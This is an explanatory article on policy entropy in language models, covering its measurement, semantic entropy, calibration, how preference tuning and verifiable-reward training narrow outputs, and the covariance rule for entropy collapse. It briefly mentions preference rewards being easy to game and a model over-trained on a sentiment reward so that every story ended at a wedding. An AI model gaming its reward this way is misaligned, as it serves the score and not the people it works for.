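# Policy Entropy as a Safety Signal in Language Models

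## What policy entropy is and how it is measured

Policy entropy measures how widely a language model spreads probability over what it might write next. It is low when one continuation is nearly always much more likely than the rest, and high when several have similar probabilities. Developers plot it during training, and a steep early fall tends to coincide with a stall in learning. A similar measure, computed on a single answer, roughly indicates how uncertain the model is, and a system can use it to decide when to decline a question or call in a person.

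The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Its simplest example is a thermostat, in which the state is the room temperature, the actions are "heater on" and "heater off", and the policy is the rule for choosing between them. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, the software draws one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

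### The training stages

A model goes through several rounds of training before release, and each can change the distribution that entropy measures. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as the sum of log P(next token | text so far), which training maximizes. If 70 per cent of the texts that begin a certain way continue with one word and 30 per cent with another, the model scores best by assigning them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so it learns to reproduce the spread in the data.

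This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with the right name, then continues with fragments of web pages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by applying the same next-token objective to pairs of prompts and good responses, so that the model learns to follow instructions and format its answers.

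Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People see alternative responses to a prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. In Lambert's formulation the training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy and π_ref a reference model, usually the one from which the reinforcement learning started. KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another, so the second term, the KL penalty, charges the policy for drifting. A larger β keeps it closer to the reference.

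Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. "Preference tuning" covers both methods. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as replacing the learned reward model with a deterministic, rule-based verifier. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, says that preference tuning relies on a learned judge of taste, whereas RLVR relies on a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

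Training on rewards changes a model's distribution differently from training on prediction. If one phrasing gets a reward of 1.0 and another 0.9, a policy that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the first, however common the second is in human writing. The KL penalty weakens this tendency but does not remove it.

The order of the stages varies. The open Tülu 3 recipe runs SFT, then preference tuning, then RLVR. In *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put reinforcement learning on reasoning and coding right after SFT and left RLHF until last, because they considered a preference reward the easiest to game. Lambert reports that some newer recipes train separate specialist models and then distil them into one. Because a finished product has been through several stages, comparing its entropy with the base model's is not enough to identify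 which stage caused a change.

### Token entropy and policy entropy

Token entropy describes a single position in the text. If p is the probability of each candidate token, then

H = −Σ p ln p,

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Suppose only three tokens have any real chance, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to about 0.80 nats. For probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 the terms are 0.020, 0.046 and 0.046, about 0.11 nats in all. A token with probability 1 gives zero; three equally likely tokens give ln 3, or 1.10. Raising e to the power of the entropy converts it into an effective number of options, here about 2.2 for the first distribution and 1.1 for the second.

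Policy entropy is the average of token entropy over the positions of sampled responses to a set of prompts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, write it as

H(π, D) = E[ (1/|y|) Σ H_t ],

where E is the average over prompts x from a dataset D and responses y that the policy generates, |y| is the length of the response in tokens, and H_t is the token entropy at position t. The levels are low in practice. In their experiments Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, began reinforcement learning at about 0.25 nats, or 1.3 effective options per token. Much of any text is nearly forced once the preceding words are in place.

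The average depends on several choices, including how much weight to give long responses. Xu and colleagues average within each response before averaging across responses, whereas Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, pool all the tokens in a group of responses and divide their total entropy by the number of tokens. If one response has 10 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.5 and another has 90 tokens with a mean of 0.1, the per-response average is 0.30 and the pooled average is 0.14.

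Entropy also depends on temperature, a setting that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution. At temperature 0.5, the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.91, 0.07, 0.02), and its entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.35 nats without any retraining. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) includes the temperature in its definition and estimates the average entropy on batches of prompts drawn at random from the training data. Hao and colleagues found that estimates from training prompts carry over well to unseen ones. Still, an entropy figure means little without its prompts, temperature and averaging rule, and a trend within one training run is safer to interpret than a difference between two papers.

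### Tokens, responses and meanings

Entropy can be measured over next tokens, whole responses or meanings, and discussions often switch between these without saying so. The entropy of the distribution over complete responses equals the expected sum of the token entropies along the way, so small values per token can add up to a large total. If responses are 200 tokens long and average only 0.05 nats per token, the total is 10 nats, the same entropy as a choice among about 22,000 equally likely responses.

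That total doesn't show whether the responses differ in any way that matters. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of how the field uses entropy, points out that a model can have high entropy over filler words and stylistic variants but little diversity in its reasoning. Token entropy can also be modest on average while the responses diverge widely, because the uncertainty is concentrated at a few branching points, such as the choice of a theorem or an algorithm, and averaging over every position dilutes it.

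*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" ten times. Four answers are "Paris", three are "It's Paris" and three are "The capital of France is Paris". If those shares match the model's probabilities, the first token has the distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and an entropy of 1.09 nats, almost the maximum for three options. The semantic entropy is zero because all ten answers fall into one group. If another model names Paris four times, Lyon three times and Marseille three times, its answers form three groups and its semantic entropy is 1.09 nats.

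| Where the spread is measured | One city in three wordings | Three different cities |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 1.09 nats | 1.09 nats |
| Whole response, if the rest is fixed | 1.09 nats | 1.09 nats |
| Meaning | 0 | 1.09 nats |

Only the last row separates a model with a settled answer from one that is close to guessing. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) makes the same argument with two sets of answers that have equal token likelihoods. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) observe in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that a token-level score can rate a model as highly uncertain about a fact when only the wording varies.

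### Missing knowledge and questions with several good answers

Grouping answers by meaning removes differences in wording, but it does not show why the meanings differ. A model asked to name a prime number below ten might answer 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often. Its semantic entropy would then be ln 4, about 1.39 nats, which is higher than in the example of the three cities, even though every answer is correct.

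Statisticians call spread aleatoric uncertainty when it comes from the question itself, and epistemic uncertainty when it comes from missing knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no further training data would improve on a forecast of 50 per cent heads. More data or a helpful passage in the prompt can reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) counts ambiguous questions and equally correct phrasings as sources of aleatoric uncertainty in language models, since a model can give varied answers in these cases without lacking any knowledge.

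*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives a formula that in principle separates the entropy of a prediction into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The aleatoric part is the entropy that remains once the model's parameters are fixed, averaged over plausible parameter settings. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the prediction and the parameters. Suppose many versions of a model, all compatible with the training data, face a question with two possible answers. If every version gives each answer a probability of one half, the total entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and all of it is aleatoric. If half the versions are certain of one answer and half are certain of the other, the pooled distribution is still one half each, and the total is still 0.69 nats. But all of it is now epistemic, because each version on its own has zero entropy.

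An operator normally has only one version of the model, and the entropy of its output cannot show which of these situations holds. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* notes that no tractable estimator of the mutual information exists at the scale of language models. High entropy is therefore better evidence of error on questions with a single right answer than on open ones. Low entropy can also mislead. In the second imagined case, any single version would give its answer with complete certainty, but half of the versions would be wrong.

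### Calibration and AUROC

Researchers compare a score with a record of right and wrong answers to find out whether it carries information about error. They use this comparison to answer two questions.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 questions that it answers with 70 per cent confidence, it should get about 70 right. If it gets only 50 right, it is overconfident. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token A, B, C or D can serve as the confidence. For free text, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample many answers to the same question, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence. Calibration applies to these confidences and not to the entropy of the same distribution, because entropy is not a probability of being right.

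AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a score ranks answers. It is the chance that the score rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers have entropies of 0.9 and 0.3, and three right answers have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which makes six pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer at 0.9 exceeds all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.3 exceeds two of them, so the score orders five of the six pairs correctly and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Real values often fall well short of 1. Hoche and colleagues report a mean of 0.76 for their best method across 18 combinations of model and dataset, against 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. An AUROC of 0.76 means that about a quarter of pairs are in the wrong order.

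A model can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If it reports 70 per cent confidence on every question and gets 70 per cent right, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same score. If it reports 99 per cent on every right answer and 98 per cent on every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but it is poorly calibrated because all the answers it gave 98 per cent confidence were wrong.

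### Training health and doubt about an answer

To monitor training health, researchers average entropy over many prompts and track how it changes over time. In the run that began at 0.25 nats, Xu and colleagues saw entropy drop sharply within the first 50 training steps and then quickly approach zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model samples. Hao and colleagues explain that once the samples for a prompt become nearly identical, their rewards no longer indicate which behaviour to strengthen, and training stagnates. Verma's troubleshooting guide therefore has engineers check entropy together with the variation in rewards and the length of responses. However, Taricco regards some reduction in entropy as desirable, since a model that learns to avoid wrong answers has fewer options left.

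When entropy is used as a sign of doubt, it is measured on one prompt at a time, and it is useful only if high values tend to go with wrong answers. The formula doesn't guarantee this. Pretraining encourages the link by rewarding probabilities that match frequencies, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are remarkably well calibrated over the meanings of their answers. They also found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically breaks this calibration.

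The five answers from the AUROC example show two ways a fall in entropy can do harm. Suppose a system refers every answer above 0.4 nats to a person, which catches the wrong answer at 0.9 but also needlessly refers the right one at 0.5. If further training divides all five entropies by four, none exceeds the threshold and the system refers nothing. The ranking is unchanged, so a new threshold of 0.1 restores the old behaviour. Suppose instead that training lowers only the entropy of the wrong answer at 0.9, to 0.05, without correcting the answer. The AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.33, which is worse than guessing. Changing the threshold can't repair this, because that answer now has the lowest entropy of the five.

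## How preference tuning narrows a model's answers

After preference tuning, a model tends to give less varied answers to the same prompt. Much of this narrowing follows from the RLHF objective, which is average reward minus a KL penalty. Anyone who knows the rewards can calculate how much narrowing this objective causes. The habits of human annotators add to it. Researchers still disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from preference tuning and how much from the supervised fine-tuning before it.

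### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises the average over responses y of

r(y) − β ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ],

where r is the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives the best possible policy in a few steps. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of

ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − r(y)/β.

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the first logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref. The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so the derivation divides them by their sum, Z, to obtain a proper distribution:

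π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z. Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β. A KL divergence is zero, its minimum, only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. DPO targets a policy of the same form.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and β is 0.1. Dividing each reward by β and exponentiating gives e^10, e^8 and e^5, or about 22,026, 2,981 and 148. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 11,013, 894 and 30, and dividing by their total gives new probabilities of 0.923, 0.075 and 0.002. Entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.28 nats, or from 2.8 effective options to 1.3.

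| Policy | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.840 | 0 | 0.840 | 1.03 nats |
| Optimum π* | 0.984 | 0.450 | 0.939 | 0.28 nats |
| Top response every time | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.931 | 0 |

The reward model in this calculation made no errors and the optimiser found the exact maximum, so the drop in entropy is not a training failure. A training run that left the entropy at 1.03 nats would not have maximised its objective. If annotators had produced the same rewards by scoring the three responses on tone or layout, the entropy would have dropped by the same amount, although training would have added no information about the subject.

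Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They show that without the KL penalty, a policy would settle on the top response even with perfect exploration and a flawless reward model. They credit the penalty with preserving the model's variety. They say variety is useful even in tasks such as translation, where a user needs only one output, because people can measure a model's uncertainty if it keeps a full distribution.

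GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and are less reassured. For any two responses a and b, Z cancels and leaves

π*(a)/π*(b) = [ π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) ] · exp[ (r(a) − r(b))/β ].

The ratio between two responses' probabilities therefore changes exponentially with the difference in their rewards. In the example, the gap of 0.2 between the top two responses multiplies their ratio by e², or about 7.4. The accounts are compatible because the remaining entropy depends heavily on β. With the same rewards, a β of 1 would leave 0.95 nats of entropy, while a β of 0.05 would leave only 0.06. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues use as an illustration, a reward gap of 0.01 would multiply the ratio by about 22,000.

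*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a more hopeful argument. It splits the penalty into two parts,

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π ln π_ref,

where H(π) is an entropy bonus and the sum favours responses that the reference model already made likely. It then proves that the optimum leaves some probability on every response that the reference model could produce, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is sound, but the guarantee is weak in practice. The third response in the example keeps a probability of 0.002, so 16 samples have about a 4 per cent chance of including it, against 97 per cent under the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the KL term as a mere counterweight, which developers have to tune carefully.

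The formula can also leave entropy unchanged or raise it. If all responses earn the same reward, π* equals the reference distribution. If rare responses earn more, entropy can rise. For example, with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a β of 0.1, an extra reward of 0.22 for the rare response makes the two equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues use this fact in a training method that raises the reward of good but rare responses. Ordinary preference data seem to lower entropy instead.

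### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators prefer familiar text, and that this preference would narrow a model even if the reward model and the optimiser were perfect. They call it typicality bias. The idea comes from cognitive psychology, where experiments have found that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily read statements as truer. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

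r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y) + noise,

where r_true is the real usefulness of the response and α the strength of the bias. The log-probability under a base model stands in for familiarity, because pretraining gives high probability to the kind of text that people often write.

Inserting this reward into the formula for π* produces a factor of exp[(α/β) ln π_ref], which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The formula already contains π_ref once, so the exponents add:

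π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising a distribution to a power above 1 sharpens it, exactly as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ would. Suppose the reference probabilities are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the three responses are equally useful. An unbiased reward would leave these probabilities unchanged. With an α of 0.4 and a β of 0.1, γ is 5, and the reward's bias toward familiar responses changes the probabilities to 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The entropy is then 0.31 nats, nearly as low as in the example where the rewards really differed.

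In creative writing this reduces variety. On factual questions it could do more harm. Suppose a base model gives a popular misconception a probability of 0.6 and the truth 0.4, and the annotators cannot tell which is right, so they rate the two differently only because one is more familiar. With γ at 5, the probability of the misconception rises to 0.88 and the entropy drops from 0.67 to 0.36 nats, so the model would be wrong more often while looking more certain.

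To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, the response to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure familiarity, and at 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5 Base.

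These estimates are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole response, so dividing 0.57 by a typical β would not give a meaningful exponent. Helpfulness also includes more than correctness. Clear writing may be both more probable and more useful, in which case part of the measured bias is a reasonable preference for clarity.

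### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, for example, instead of asking for one joke. They argue that a narrowed model still gives the most typical response to any prompt, but the typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, the probabilities averaged over ten trials were close to the frequencies of state names in a pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Direct prompting kept producing California and Texas.

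In creative writing the method raised a measure of semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under direct prompting. People who compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also noticed the change, though a plain request for several items achieved part of it and, for jokes, nearly all of it:

| Task | One item at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
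|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

An independent test casts more doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o reached 92.8 per cent coverage with the plain request in the user prompt and 77.6 per cent with the original Verbalized Sampling instruction in the system prompt. Moving the plain request to the system prompt cut its coverage to 76.3 per cent, so the instruction's placement mattered far more than the mention of probabilities.

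Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's output on a poetry task at successive training stages. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30 per cent, so the tuned model could still produce much of the variety it no longer showed by default. Ordinary questions still get the narrow distribution, so entropy measured on them will be low.

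Typicality bias can explain only part of the decline in the Tülu figures, because the larger drop, of nearly 25 points, came during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference pairs.

### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) had earlier compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B, a small model by present standards, to summarise Reddit posts and follow instructions. For summarisation they had about 120,000 posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of 16 outputs from the fine-tuned model, without reinforcement learning.

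To measure variety, the researchers drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and computed three scores. The first counted distinct sequences of one to five words, adjusted for length. The second measured how much the summaries differed in meaning, using the distances between them in Sentence-BERT, a model that places texts of similar meaning close together. The third used a classifier to count how often statements from different summaries contradicted or implied each other.

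For a single prompt, RLHF outputs varied much less in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's, but the contradiction score showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, one per post, and found that RLHF lowered variety only slightly. Best-of-16 sampling did not lower it on the wording and meaning scores, so the reward model alone cannot account for the drop. Initial experiments on instruction following showed no meaningful differences in variety. Kirk and colleagues suspected that this was because their measures suit outputs of about a sentence better than long replies.

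Despite the loss, RLHF models produced better outputs than supervised fine-tuned models, as judged by GPT-4. This held for both familiar kinds of input and unfamiliar ones, such as news articles for a model trained on Reddit posts. The advantage grew most on instructions with several dependent steps, the hardest shift tested. On the milder shifts, both kinds of model lost about the same amount of quality.

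They then raised the KL penalty, expecting to trade some quality for variety, but both quality and variety within a prompt fell. According to the formula for π*, variety should have risen, because a larger β pulls the policy back towards the more varied fine-tuned model. However, the formula describes the optimum, which a real training run with a neural network may not reach.

### The dispute over text-davinci-002

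The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse had spread before Kirk and colleagues tested it, partly because of a widely read online post from 2022. The post described oddly uniform answers from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, and mistakenly attributed them to RLHF. When asked whether bugs are real, the model tended to reply that the question had no single answer. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

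OpenAI's documentation then showed that the company had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, using human-written demonstrations and model outputs that reviewers had rated 7 out of 7. The post was corrected, but its observations largely held up, although a reader who repeated the question about bugs got the evasive reply only about 36 per cent of the time, and a plain "yes" slightly more often. Human preference may still have played a part, because keeping only top-rated outputs also trains a model towards whatever reviewers like.

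A later post examined text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and compared it with text-davinci-002 and with code-davinci-002, the base model of both. On a few prompts that asked for random numbers, no model consistently had the lowest entropy, and on one prompt the base model had the lowest. The authors argued that the KL penalty in RLHF should limit the loss of entropy, and that ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such constraint. Their evidence was thin because every prompt asked for a single number. They later added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report had shown worse calibration after post-training.

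One commenter objected to using per-token entropy to measure how varied a model's answers are. People who generated poems with text-davinci-003 kept getting the same cheerful rhymes, whatever the entropy plots showed. The commenter recalled a GPT model that OpenAI researchers had over-trained on a reward for positive sentiment, so that its stories kept leading to a wedding party. Such a model could have many good options at each token and still always end its stories the same way.

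### Wording, meaning and training data

Later measurements support the commenter. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the open seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. Variety of meaning, measured with Sentence-BERT, fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in the two main finished models, while variety of wording held steady or rose. In story writing, the reasoning model's meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so a monitor that measured only wording would have shown an increase in variety.

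Olmo 3 also helps to separate the training method from the training data. The Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models, which answer directly, both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. For Think, the fine-tuning examples were reasoning traces from only two teacher models. Instruct used a broader mix of sources. Karouzos and colleagues express each stage's effect as a share of the base model's variety of meaning:

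| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

DPO removed almost no variety from the Think line but nearly a quarter of the original variety from the Instruct line, apparently because fine-tuning had left Think with little variety to remove. This makes it hard to attribute the narrowing to a single training stage. The comparison is also not controlled, because the developers started Instruct's fine-tuning from the already narrowed Think model, and Instruct regained some of its variety during that stage. Suppressing the written reasoning in the Think models lowered accuracy on hard tasks but did not restore variety in their answers. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Format* that the prompting conventions around a request, which are separate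 from the training stages, may also suppress variety.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so a fall in diversity does not by itself show whether a model has lost errors or good alternatives. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right in 56 per cent of single attempts and the finished Think model in 93 per cent, which means that many distinct wrong answers had disappeared. When Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity among correct outputs alone, 38 per cent of the drop remained on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and 83 per cent remained on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions with checkable formats.

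Fine-tuning can also leave a model too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with the people they are supposed to imitate, using the collision probability. This is the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, which is Σ p² for a distribution p. In the RLHF example, the collision probability is 0.38 for the reference distribution and 0.86 for the tuned one, a ratio of 2.25. When a model's collision probability is divided by that of human answers, a ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

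Skobelev and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models of two to four billion parameters on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1. On programming problems, the two Qwen models wrote more varied solutions than human programmers, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. The researchers explain why a model's answers can be either more or less varied than people's. When the data are limited, random differences between training runs raise the expected ratio, and so does the square of any systematic error. A third term depends on which answers the systematic error affects. If the model gives too little probability to the answers that are common among people, this term is negative and can outweigh the other two.

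Further supervised training on human answers moved the median ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it, though not always immediately. With small amounts of survey data, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before recovering. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey stayed within 10 per cent of the human level. The gap between the two collision probabilities is provably no larger than the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that fits the human data closely enough must also match their variety.

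The finding applies to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to match the human distribution. RLHF and DPO instead train it toward π*. Skobelev and colleagues distinguish the error caused by limited data or imperfect training from the distance between π* and the human distribution. More data can reduce the error, but the distance can remain however much preference data a developer collects.

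## Why reinforcement learning on checked answers lowers entropy

Entropy collapse is common in RLVR runs, even when the objective requires little narrowing. A program checks each answer, so annotators' tastes cannot narrow the model through the reward. If a correct response earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and there is no KL penalty, the policy only has to eliminate wrong responses to earn the maximum, whether it has one correct response or a thousand. Entropy collapses because of how individual updates change the distribution. Researchers disagree about whether losing entropy is necessary for higher accuracy or merely accompanies it.

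### The covariance rule

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, adapted an earlier analysis by Jiacai Liu into a rule for the change in entropy over one training step. A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, z(a) for each token a. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p(a) = exp z(a) / Σ exp z.

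Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount Δz(a). Raising every logit equally has no effect, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average, m:

δp(a) ≈ p(a) [Δz(a) − m].

The entropy −Σ p ln p changes by −Σ (ln p + 1) δp. Probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero and the "+ 1" drops out. Substituting δp leaves

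ΔH ≈ −Σ p(a) ln p(a) [Δz(a) − m] = −Cov(ln p, Δz).

The covariance is positive, and entropy falls, when the tokens that were already likely receive the larger increases.

How much each logit moves depends on the token's advantage A(a), which is how much better it scored than the policy's average in that situation. Under natural policy gradient, a method that measures its steps by how far the distribution moves, Δz(a) = ηA(a), where η is the step size. The rule becomes

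ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p, A).

If three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 nats. If only the most likely token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.7 and the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. Advantages differ from rewards only by a constant, so ln p has the same covariance with either. That covariance is the average of ln p times the reward, 0.7 × (−0.36) = −0.25, minus the product of their averages, −0.80 × 0.7 = −0.56, which gives 0.31. The rule therefore predicts that entropy falls by 0.31η. For η = 0.1, the predicted drop is 0.031 nats and the exact drop is 0.032.

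If only the rare third token earns the reward, the covariance is −0.15 and entropy rises by 0.15η. Ordinary policy gradient, in which Δz(a) = ηp(a)A(a), gives smaller changes in the same directions:

| The only token that earns 1 | Advantages | Natural policy gradient | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.7) | 0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | −0.31η | −0.10η |
| Second (0.2) | −0.2, 0.8, −0.2 | +0.16η | +0.07η |
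| Third (0.1) | −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 | +0.15η | +0.03η |

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that raising a single token's logit increases entropy if the token's probability is below exp(−H) and lowers entropy if it is above. Here H is 0.80, so the threshold is exp(−0.80), or 0.45. Since exp(H) is the effective number of options, a token counts as common if its probability is higher than it would be in an even choice among that many options.

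Such a rise is temporary. If training keeps rewarding the third token, entropy peaks at 0.99 nats when that token's probability reaches 0.37, then falls towards zero as the probability approaches 1.

Entropy falls because the advantages are related to the probabilities the policy assigns. Wang and colleagues show that without this relation, increases and decreases in entropy cancel on average, to first order, when the policy learns from its own fresh samples. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that the covariance between advantage and probability starts out positive if a base model already gives correct answers more probability than wrong ones. This makes a capable base model especially prone to losing entropy.

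### How well the rule holds

The derivation is first-order, so it omits terms in the square and higher powers of the step size. It also assumes a tabular policy, in which every token in every context has its own adjustable logit. In a real network, all contexts share the same weights, so an update on one problem also shifts the probabilities on others.

Later work relaxes the tabular assumption. Petrenko and colleagues derive a general formula that includes how much a parameter change for one token also affects the others. Without those interactions, it reduces to a rule much like the one above. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewarding a response lowers entropy, and penalising it raises entropy, whenever the response's probability exceeds a certain baseline. In the paper's training runs with Qwen3-4B-Base,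 average log-probabilities were well above that baseline.

Their analysis also explains why entropy falls under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that most of these studies use. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight responses are correct, tokens in the correct ones get 0.58 and tokens in the wrong ones get −1.73. These advantages average zero over the group, but Li and colleagues found that the model was consistently more confident in its correct responses than in its wrong ones, which gave the entropy-lowering updates more weight.

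To test the rule, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and treated each whole response as a single action. The covariance and the drop in entropy both started large and shrank along similar curves. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was higher on easy prompts, where the likely answers were more often right.

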